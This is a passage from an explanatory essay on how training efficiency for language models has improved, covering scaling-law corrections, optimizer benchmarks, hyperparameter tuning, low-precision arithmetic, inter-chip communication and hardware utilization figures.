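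Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's method and then corrected its problems in turn, using more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

| Version of the experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 |
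| Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 |

(Kaplan's own unadjusted figure was 0.88. The 0.73 came from a later correction for batch size.)

The errors were largest in small models. Kaplan's formula for compute left out the output layer, which accounts for about 10% of the total in the larger models of this set but about 90% in the smallest. Every run also warmed up the learning rate over 1.57 billion tokens, as many as some of the small models should have trained on in total. These models needed extra data to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data looked high at small scale and seemed to grow slowly from there. The smallest models also trained for only a few hundred steps, because the batch size was fixed at about half a million tokens. Correcting the learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had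 blamed, made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, offer a simpler explanation: Kaplan left the embeddings out of the parameter count. They took Chinchilla's loss formula, simulated models in Kaplan's size range, counted parameters as Kaplan had, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and got 0.49 with all the parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

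In Pearce and Song's analysis, the counting error alone produces Kaplan's 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues needed both the counting error and the long warm-up to get 0.72. How much each cause contributed is still unclear, but both groups agree that the problems distort results mainly at small scale and fade as models grow. Kaplan's team fitted its curve to small models, where the distortion was worst, and then used it to give advice about large models, which the distortion no longer affected.

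### What the wrong ratio cost

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost by treating Chinchilla's loss formula as the truth:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grows. They calculated the loss from dividing compute between model size and data as Kaplan advised, then worked out how much compute would reach the same loss with the best division. They report a gain of 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute they give for a notable model in 2023. The other rows below apply the same formulas at different levels of compute.

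| Compute (FLOPs) | Kaplan's division | Best division | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27B parameters, 6.2B tokens | 0.23B parameters, 7.3B tokens | 1.01× |
| 10²¹ | 7.7B parameters, 22B tokens | 1.8B parameters, 91B tokens | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50B parameters, 43B tokens | 5.8B parameters, 370B tokens | 3.7× |
| 10²³ | 220B parameters, 75B tokens | 15B parameters, 1,100B tokens | 7.3× |

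At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, within the range that Kaplan's team tested, the two divisions almost coincide and the mistake does no harm. Even a moderately wrong ratio raises the loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. But the wrong exponent pushes the ratio further off as compute increases. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's model has nearly nine times too many parameters, and the shortage of data contributes 0.43 to its loss, compared with only 0.09 from the limit on model size. Experiments at the original scale could not have revealed a gain of 3.7×.

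The estimate depends on the constants in the loss formula. Pearce and Song list an alternative set from a re-analysis by Epoch AI. With these, the same calculation gives about 2.4×. Other formulas may be more accurate. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula combining features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's had about a third of Chinchilla's error when extrapolating to other model sizes on one set of runs.

A larger uncertainty is what developers actually did. The 3.7× estimate is based on the assumption that they followed Kaplan's advice exactly and then switched to Chinchilla's, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody outside the companies knows which policy the developers used. The full-size GPT-3 departed substantially from Kaplan's advice. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. For the same compute, Kaplan's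 formula gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the loss formula above, following that advice would have used about 11 times as much compute as necessary, while GPT-3's real ratio used about 3 times as much. If other developers departed from Kaplan's advice to a similar degree, switching to Chinchilla's brought a smaller gain in practice than the formula implies.

### Where transfer breaks

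Settings tuned on a small model can work poorly on a large one even when engineers follow the scaling rules. Yang and colleagues found that μP generally needs a small model with a width of at least about 256, trained for at least 5,000 steps. μP also doesn't carry over settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data, such as dropout, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size.

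Learning-rate schedules are harder to transfer than single numbers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules at five training lengths and found that the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. As with population-based training, cutting the learning rate early helps only in the short term, so a team can't find the best schedule for a long run by optimizing the start of the run alone.

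In experiments by Porian and colleagues, some gains clearly depended on scale. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets, a very large improvement, but barely changed it at the largest. Learning-rate decay helped more as compute grew. A team that ranked these changes by their effect on tiny models would put them in the wrong order for large ones. The same risk applies to tricks from public speed contests, because those contests usually involve a single small model.

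Other settings depend on batch size, which usually changes with model size. The Adam setting β₂ controls how many past steps the optimizer averages over when it scales its updates. Porian and colleagues found that the common value of 0.95 worked poorly with small batches, which need an average over more steps. Small experiments often use small batches, so a team that keeps β₂ fixed can also misjudge how the learning rate should change with model size.

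A learning rate predicted for a large model only needs to be roughly right, provided training stays stable. Dey and colleagues found that the loss depended much less on the learning rate when models trained on more tokens per parameter, and in the Step Law experiments the loss changed little across a broad range around the best settings.

Stability can't always be checked on small models, though. In November 2026 the Russian company Yandex released a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. According to its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the settings that scaling laws predicted made the outputs of the model's expert sub-networks grow out of control. To keep the predicted learning rate, the team had to add a penalty on those outputs. They also found that loss on held-out training text poorly predicted how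 different versions ranked on benchmarks, so settings that minimise the loss may not produce the most capable model.

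## How much tuning changes results in controlled comparisons

A training method's results depend partly on its settings, so an experiment that compares two methods also compares how well each was tuned. Researchers separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the method by varying the settings of a single method, or by tuning an old and a new method equally carefully. Most of the recent studies of this kind are about optimizers.

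### The weak baseline in optimizer research

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Papers proposing a replacement often report reaching the same loss 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list seven papers that took AdamW's settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 recipe, five of which claimed a 2× speedup for a new optimizer. The group found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. The recipe's peak rate was 0.0006, less than a tenth of the 0.008 that worked best in the group's own setup for a model of about that size.

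To compare the methods fairly, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives the same way. They started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a list. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. In one AdamW search, doubling the warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. This procedure can miss improvements that require changing two settings together.

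The full search took too much compute to repeat at every size, so for larger models the group retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted between the small experiments. For the largest model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, it extrapolated the best values of those settings with a fitted formula.

With equal tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Optimizers that adjust each weight separately, as AdamW does, averaged less than 1.2 times its speed. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and Soap, which transform the update to a whole matrix of weights, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only about 1.1 times as fast, and Muon's average score on a set of standard tests was no better than AdamW's (66.98 against 67.15).

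These speedups are measured in training tokens, not hours. Matrix-based optimizers need more computation per step, though a good implementation keeps the increase below 10%. An increase close to 10% would cancel a 1.1× reduction in tokens.

Optimizers work best with different settings, so using the same ones for all of them can make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls. A fault elsewhere in the setup can weaken even a tuned baseline. The developers of Sophia, one of the optimizers with a claimed 2× speedup, had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With properly shuffled data,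 Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below 500 million parameters.

### Whether the remaining speedup shrinks with model size

Wen and colleagues fitted curves to their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, which would make it a poor choice for commercial models. But the developers of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, used a variant of Muon. This isn't a controlled test, but it is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

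Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the decline comes mainly from poor hyperparameter settings in the larger models. They derived μP-style scaling rules for Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo. With these rules, all three stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when the scaling was wrong.

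The rule for adjusting the learning rate to a model's width depends on the optimizer. Under μP, Adam's learning rate for hidden layers falls in proportion to width, but Muon's depends only on the ratio of a layer's number of outputs to inputs, which usually stays the same as the model widens. An engineer who makes a model eight times wider and applies Adam's rule to Muon therefore sets the rate eight times too low. Qiu and colleagues point to one large study of Muon that used Adam's rule.

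Even small errors in the settings can distort a measured speedup. If loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, the slowest rate Qiu and colleagues cite, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% difference in compute. At that rate, the 1% improvement from tuning warm-up and batch size in the AdamW search above could correspond to about a 20% difference in compute.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues checked their extrapolated settings with a full search only for AdamW, and those settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. Muon's settings may have been worse, in which case its advantage could be larger than 1.1×. Qiu and colleagues reduced weight decay as models became wider, while Wen and colleagues retuned only the learning rate for Muon. It is unclear whether this explains the difference between their results, and neither group tested models anywhere near commercial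 size.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another benchmark with extensive tuning, ranked the optimizers differently, with Mars and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make each update noisier, and Mars and AdEMAMix reduce that noise. Hardware probably influenced the choice of batch size, since the benchmark mostly used one to eight GPUs and Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips.

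### How far tuning can close the gap between SGD and Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimizer, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, usually averaged over recent steps (momentum). Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Researchers had long found SGD much worse than Adam for language models, and some reported that it couldn't train them at all.

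Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers on a model with 160 million parameters. Every run used 1.3 billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer steps. The results are in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Sequences per batch | Steps | Adam | SGD |
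|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 40,000 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| 256 | about 10,000 | 28.2 | 33.1 |
| 1,024 | about 2,500 | 29.4 | 65.9 |

Tuning nearly closed the gap between SGD and Adam at the smallest batch size, but a huge gap remained at the largest. In longer runs with even smaller batches, SGD slightly outperformed Adam, including on a model with a billion parameters. SGD could also catch up at larger batch sizes if it had enough extra steps.

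In a further experiment, Srećković and colleagues swapped the sizes of Adam's and SGD's updates while keeping their directions. Adam's direction with SGD's step size performed about as well as Adam, while the reverse combination performed like SGD. With large batches, SGD's main problem was therefore the direction of its updates, which tuning the learning rate can't correct.

Their theoretical explanation is based on a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. A larger batch makes the sign more reliable, so progress per step initially grows with the square root of the batch size. Early in training, SGD's average progress per step doesn't depend on batch size, so SGD mostly needs more steps.

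SGD may have beaten Adam with very small batches partly because Adam was poorly tuned. Srećković and colleagues fixed Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout, a value that Porian and colleagues had found to work poorly with small batches. Training with tiny batches also has limited practical benefit because they can't keep many chips busy. The billion-parameter run took five days on one GPU.

### Earlier cases in which tuning changed the ranking

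Before Transformers became standard, tuning moved the oldest of three language-model designs from last place to first. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used an automatic tuner on the LSTM and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had found. They ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. On Penn Treebank, a small text benchmark, the best published perplexities (lower is better) for models of roughly 25 million parameters had been 69.0 for a plain LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, the highway network 62.2 and NAS 59.7. The LSTM's lead over NAS was 1.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a difference of 1.0 reliable.

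They also changed the models, which accounts for some of that improvement. A one-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters gives a cleaner measure of the effect of tuning. On another benchmark, Wikitext-2, it scored 76.3 with the settings that worked best on Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned on Wikitext-2 itself. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned LSTM could beat more complex designs.

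*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) updated the training of ResNet, an image-recognition design from 2015. Better training methods alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer version from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small architectural changes raised it to 83.4%. The training methods contributed almost three-quarters of the improvement, but they did not save compute, because the model went through the data 350 times instead of 90.

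The size of each contribution also depended on the order of the changes. Longer training lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when Bello and colleagues first added it, because the model began to memorise its training images. It helped only once they had added methods that prevent memorisation. Dropout, one of those methods, would have looked harmful if tested alone, because it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Reducing weight decay then raised accuracy by 1.5 points, because dropout and weight decay together had restricted the model too much.

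Some influential settings never appear in the main description of a method. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO. Both limit how much an agent's behaviour changes in one update, and researchers generally credited PPO's better results to its new way of doing this. But the standard PPO code contained nine other details, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, that the PPO paper barely mentioned. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots with and without these details.

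| Average reward | TRPO | TRPO with the details | PPO without the details | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, the implementation details improved TRPO by 21% and PPO by 17%, while switching from TRPO to PPO with the details held fixed improved results by only 2% to 5%. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO, but the tuning was uneven: Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and gave PPO the standard set.

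### Tuning as a gain and as a confounder

Better hyperparameters save compute, but tuning only one method distorts a comparison. At around 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found that tuning AdamW's learning rate gave a gain of up to 2×, and replacing a well-tuned AdamW gave up to another 1.4×. Switching from the GPT-3 recipe to the best new optimizer could therefore save up to 2.8×, with two-thirds of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, coming from tuning. A paper that tuned only the new optimizer could attribute the whole gain to it.

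The bias usually favours the new method. Researchers adjust their own method repeatedly while developing it, which Melis and colleagues describe as nearly unavoidable, but they often copy the baseline's settings from an older paper. A larger search is also more likely to find a lucky run. The bias can favour AdamW instead if researchers use its settings for an optimizer that needs different ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends giving each method a comparable tuning budget. Its requirements for a strong AdamW baseline cover settings such as the learning rate, warm-up, decay schedule, weight decay, batch size and numerical precision.

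Whether an untuned baseline is a mistake depends on the purpose of the comparison. If developers did train with poor settings, correcting them saved compute, and an estimate of historical progress should count that saving as a gain from tuning. But developers can make that saving only once. A company that already tunes AdamW carefully would get at most the 1.4× speedup, and perhaps much less at commercial scale. Published speedups over weak baselines therefore overstate what new methods add and hide some of what tuning has already contributed.

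### Efficiency and ceilings in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied the choices developers make in this stage, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number DeepSeek had used, on older chips, for the reinforcement learning of its R1-Zero model.

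Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and measured how often it solved mathematics problems held out from training. The group described each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible improvement, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A change can therefore make training more efficient, raise the ceiling, or both.

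Numerical precision had one of the largest effects in the early comparisons. The programs that generate answers and the ones that update the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and training is sensitive to the mismatch. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the loss function also raised it considerably, but that changes the training objective, so it isn't a tweak in the sense used here. With the older loss function, DAPO, the ceiling also depended on a hyperparameter that limits the size of updates. Its replacement, CISPO, worked about equally well across a wide range of values for the equivalent setting, so part of its benefit is that it needs less tuning.

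Other choices mainly affected efficiency. These included how to average the loss across answers, how to normalise the rewards and which problems to repeat. Letting the model generate new answers while its weights were still updating reduced idle time, made training much more efficient and slightly raised the ceiling.

A change that raises the performance ceiling can also slow progress. The table gives the group's fitted values for three versions of its final recipe, ScaleRL. The last column is calculated from the formula.

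| Version | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the improvement | GPU-hours to 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Batch of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,300 | 36,000 |

After 8,000 GPU-hours, the larger-batch version has made only about 37% of its eventual improvement. A team that stopped testing then would probably reject it, even though it ends up better.

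When a change raises the performance ceiling, as the precision fix did, its compute-equivalent gain is undefined for targets above the old ceiling, because no amount of compute would reach them without the change. If a change affects only efficiency, its compute-equivalent gain can be calculated as in pretraining.

Khatri and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within 0.02 of one another, about as much as repeated runs vary. The precision fix now made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. The new loss function no longer clearly raised the ceiling, but it improved efficiency. Several components apparently prevent the same instability, so their separate gains overlap.

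### What a 94% share of variance means

In one large set of experiments, however, hyperparameters seem to have mattered much less than architecture. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two AI agents ran on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in the results, and differences within each architecture, which Li attributes to hyperparameters, explained 6%.

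The calculation used 838 runs, grouped into 12 architectures, that were completed after Li had fixed several bugs. The share explained by architecture is the variance between the architectures' average scores divided by the total variance across all runs. It depends on which architectures and settings the agents happened to try. For example, suppose two architectures have equal numbers of runs, average scores 8 points apart, and a standard deviation of 1 point within each. Each average is 4 points from the overall mean, so the variance between the architectures is 4² = 16. The variance within them is 1, so architecture explains 16/17 of the total, or 94%.

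If the agents try a wider range of learning rates and the standard deviation within each architecture rises to 4 points, architecture's share falls to 50%, even though the averages stay the same. If they keep the original narrow range but replace the weaker architecture with one only 1 point behind the better one, the share falls to 20%. None of these percentages measures how much a team could gain by tuning the best architecture.

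Li's results vary in this way. The share fell from 94% to 50% when Li took ten runs from each architecture so that the most popular architectures no longer dominated. The share was 75% on a second collision dataset, but that figure comes from only 31 runs.

Much of the 94% probably comes from a few very poor choices. Each experiment trained a small network on top of an existing vision model, or backbone, whose weights stayed fixed. The best result with V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. One image-only backbone never got above 0.56. Among runs that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of network on top explained 3.5% of the variance, and everything else, including hyperparameters and random noise, explained the other 96.5%.

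The labels also cover more than their names imply. Switching backbones changes the architecture and the data and compute used to produce the pretrained weights. The remaining 6% includes the effects of hyperparameters, other choices such as the loss function, and random noise.

The 94% doesn't contradict the optimizer studies, because Li measured how widely scores varied, while Wen and colleagues measured how much training a better setting saves. A share of variance doesn't measure compute savings, so a setting that explains very little of the variance could still save a lot of compute. To compare the two kinds of change in compute, someone would have to tune each architecture at several training budgets and find how much compute each needs to reach the same score.

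## How engineering gets more training out of the same chips

Engineers can also speed up training by writing code that keeps the chips busier, without changing the model, its settings or the number of FLOPs. Their main measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ peak FLOPs per second

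Suppose one Nvidia H100 chip trains a model with 7 billion parameters at 10,000 tokens per second. That takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, or 420 teraFLOP/s. The chip's peak is about 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers have used. The MFU is therefore about 42%, and better use of the chip could make training at most 2.4 times as fast.

Real programs can't reach the peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, cites an estimate that an H100 reaches at most 794.5 teraFLOP/s even when it only multiplies matrices. With that limit, the possible speedup in the example falls to 1.9×. The study's training runs averaged 558 teraFLOP/s, an MFU of 56%.

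Published MFU figures aren't always comparable, because some developers count the arithmetic for comparing tokens in attention, which the simple formula leaves out. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports an MFU of 44% for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The simple formula gives about 34% for the same run.

### Memory traffic

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large memory beside the processor and does its arithmetic on small pieces copied into much faster memory on the chip. Multiplying large matrices takes many operations for each number copied, so the arithmetic units stay busy. Simpler steps, such as normalization, take only a few operations per number, so the chip spends most of their running time waiting for data. Kernel fusion combines several such steps into one GPU program, called a kernel, which reads the data once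 and writes only the final result.

Attention benefits most from this. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each attention unit in a layer produces a table of 67 million scores, which takes up 134 megabytes in BF16. Each processing unit on the chip has only a few hundred kilobytes of fast memory, so ordinary code writes the table to slow memory and reads it back to apply softmax, which converts each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the row's total, which depends on every score in the row. FlashAttention, which appeared in 2022, processes a small tile of the table at a time. It keeps a running total for each row and rescales the partial result whenever a larger score appears, so it never has to store the full table.

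Programmers have rewritten FlashAttention for successive generations of chips. The latest version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), is for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. These chips multiply matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but calculate exponentials no faster. For a tile of 128 × 128 scores, the matrix multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles at the H100's rate and the exponentials take 1,024, so the exponentials can run during the multiplications. On a B200 both take 1,024 cycles, and any delay in the exponentials holds up the rest.

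Zadouri and colleagues moved some of the exponentials to other arithmetic units, which approximate them with polynomials, and skipped most of the rescaling. Their kernel reached up to 1,613 teraFLOP/s, 71% of the chip's peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library. Nvidia has since doubled the speed of exponentials in its B300 chips, which removes part of the problem the new code solved.

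Later improvements to the same kernel have been smaller. About six months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) described a kernel that was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. In the form of attention that language models use, where each token draws only on earlier ones, the new kernel was 8% faster at computing the corrections to the weights but 1.5% slower at making predictions. Attention is also only part of a training step, so if it takes a fifth of the time, a 7.3% faster kernel speeds up the whole run by 1.4%.

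### Number precision

Shorter numbers take less time to multiply, less memory to store and less time to send between chips. Developers moved most of their arithmetic from 32-bit numbers (FP32) to 16-bit numbers (BF16). Many have since moved to 8 bits (FP8), and some now use 4 bits (FP4). According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a GB200 multiplies matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16 and four times as fast in FP4. A GB300 multiplies them six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16.

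FP4 can represent only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. To cover a wider range, Nvidia's version gives each group of 16 numbers a shared scale. If the largest number in a group is 12, the scale is 2, and a 5 in that group becomes either 4 or 6. Always rounding the same way would add a steady bias to training, so the code rounds gradients up or down at random, and the errors roughly cancel. Nvidia also had to keep some layers in a format with more bits, because training failed when every linear layer (the matrix multiplications that hold most of the weights) used FP4.

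Nvidia tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost identical (62.58%, compared with 62.62% for FP8), but the average on coding tests was lower (56.7%, compared with 59.5%).

Hu measured speed, which the test did not, using a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. Most of the theoretical fourfold speedup disappeared in practice, because converting and rearranging the numbers takes time and parts of the model stay in BF16.

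| FP4 version | Speed relative to BF16 | Final training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's code, last four layers in BF16 | 1.44× | 0.87% higher | 0.30% higher |
| Nvidia's code, FP4 in all layers | 1.47× | 1.34% higher | 0.42% higher |
| Hu's fastest version | 2.01× | 6.53% higher | 6.70% higher |
| Hu's version with a step that spreads out extreme values | 1.98× | 2.11% higher | 0.30% lower |

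A higher loss offsets some of the time saved. The Chinchilla loss formula implies that a BF16 run could match a loss 0.87% higher with about three-quarters of the compute, which reduces the 1.44× speedup in the first row to about 1.1×. Using the validation loss instead gives a net speedup of about 1.3×. In the last row, the training loss implies almost no net gain, while the validation loss implies the full 2×. Hu trained each version only once and took the final training loss from a single batch, so the experiment doesn't settle how much FP4 saves.

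The speedup from FP8 can also be well below the theoretical figure. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that switching from BF16 to FP8 on GB200 chips raised throughput by only 1.22× for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Matrix multiplication takes less than half of this model's running time, so doubling the speed of that operation can't raise throughput by much more than that.

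FP4 can be useful even on chips that can't do FP4 arithmetic. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) describes a way to store and send some values in FP4 on chips of the H100's generation, then convert them to FP8 for the calculations. This method reduced memory use and increased throughput for a model with 671 billion parameters.

### Communication between chips

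Training a large model on a large dataset takes many chips, and engineers divide the work among them in several ways. In data parallelism, groups of chips train copies of the model on different text and combine their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices between chips, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can put the expert sub-networks on different chips, which then have to exchange tokens in every expert layer.

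A pipeline wastes time because later chips have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and earlier ones finish first. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives the idle time as a fraction of the computing time:

idle fraction = (P − 1) / (V × M)

P is the number of pipeline positions, V is the number of separate blocks of layers at each position, and M is the number of small batches passing through. With four positions, one block at each and ten small batches, the fraction is 3/10, or 30%. Giving each position two smaller blocks halves the fraction to 15% but requires more messages.

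Larger clusters raise the idle fraction again. If the total batch size is fixed, doubling the number of pipelines halves the number of small batches each one gets, and the idle fraction goes from 15% back to 30%. Meta's MFU fell from 43% on 8,000 H100s to 41% on 16,000, which Meta attributes to the smaller batch per group.

Engineers also overlap communication with calculation, so that chips send one set of results while working on the next. When the AI company Reflection trained its mixture-of-experts model Beam, the normalization kernel prevented this overlap because it occupied so many of each chip's processors that the communication kernels couldn't run at the same time. Replacing that kernel cut the time per training step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

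The best optimizations depend on the hardware. Nvidia's engineers estimate that, without optimization, exchanging tokens between experts can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. On H100s, the fastest links connect only eight chips, so a 64-chip expert group spans eight servers. The engineers ran the slow exchange between them at the same time as calculation, which required extra memory that was available only because FP8 had freed some. On GB200s, the fastest links connect 72 chips, and the exchange was no longer the main problem. Instead, the ordinary processor directing the chips couldn't issue instructions as fast as the chips finished kernels, so the engineers recorded long sequences of kernels that a chip could run from a single instruction.

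### Failures and restarts

The chips in a training run normally work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop thousands. The job then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeats the steps completed since then. MFU usually leaves out this lost time. Engineers account for it separately by measuring goodput, or effective training time, the share of the run spent on steps that count towards the final model.

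Early large training runs lost a lot of time to failures. Meta trained OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips and lost 56% of the total time to failures, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16 times as many chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, but kept effective training time above 90%. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant human help. ByteDance later reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

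Newer clusters don't automatically do as well. Reflection pretrained Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s and had to restart 103 times. Goodput was 77%, partly because the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. For the last fifth of the steps, engineers adjusted the alerts, checkpoint frequency and detection of faulty hardware, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. This 1.26× gain is slightly more than Nvidia got from switching DeepSeek-V3 to FP8.

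Beam also typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed after each restart, which reduced its average MFU from 21% to 18%. Multiplying 18% by the 77% goodput gives about 14% of the chips' theoretical peak over the whole period.

### Whether utilization has risen

OpenAI didn't publish an MFU for GPT-3, but two later papers allow an estimate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs, and *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) gives its training time as the equivalent of 405 years on one Nvidia V100. Dividing the compute by the time gives about 25 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 20% of the V100's peak of 125.

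The figure for Meta's first LLaMA model comes from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), and the figure for ByteDance's MegaScale system comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. The figures for Google's PaLM and for Llama 4 come from *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an earlier version of Steven Byrnes's essay. The commenter wrote it largely with the AI model Claude, but its figures for Llama 3 and MegaScale match the other sources. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from Nvidia's benchmark and a peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s.

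| Model or system | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10,000 V100 | about 20% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 49% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 41% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% |
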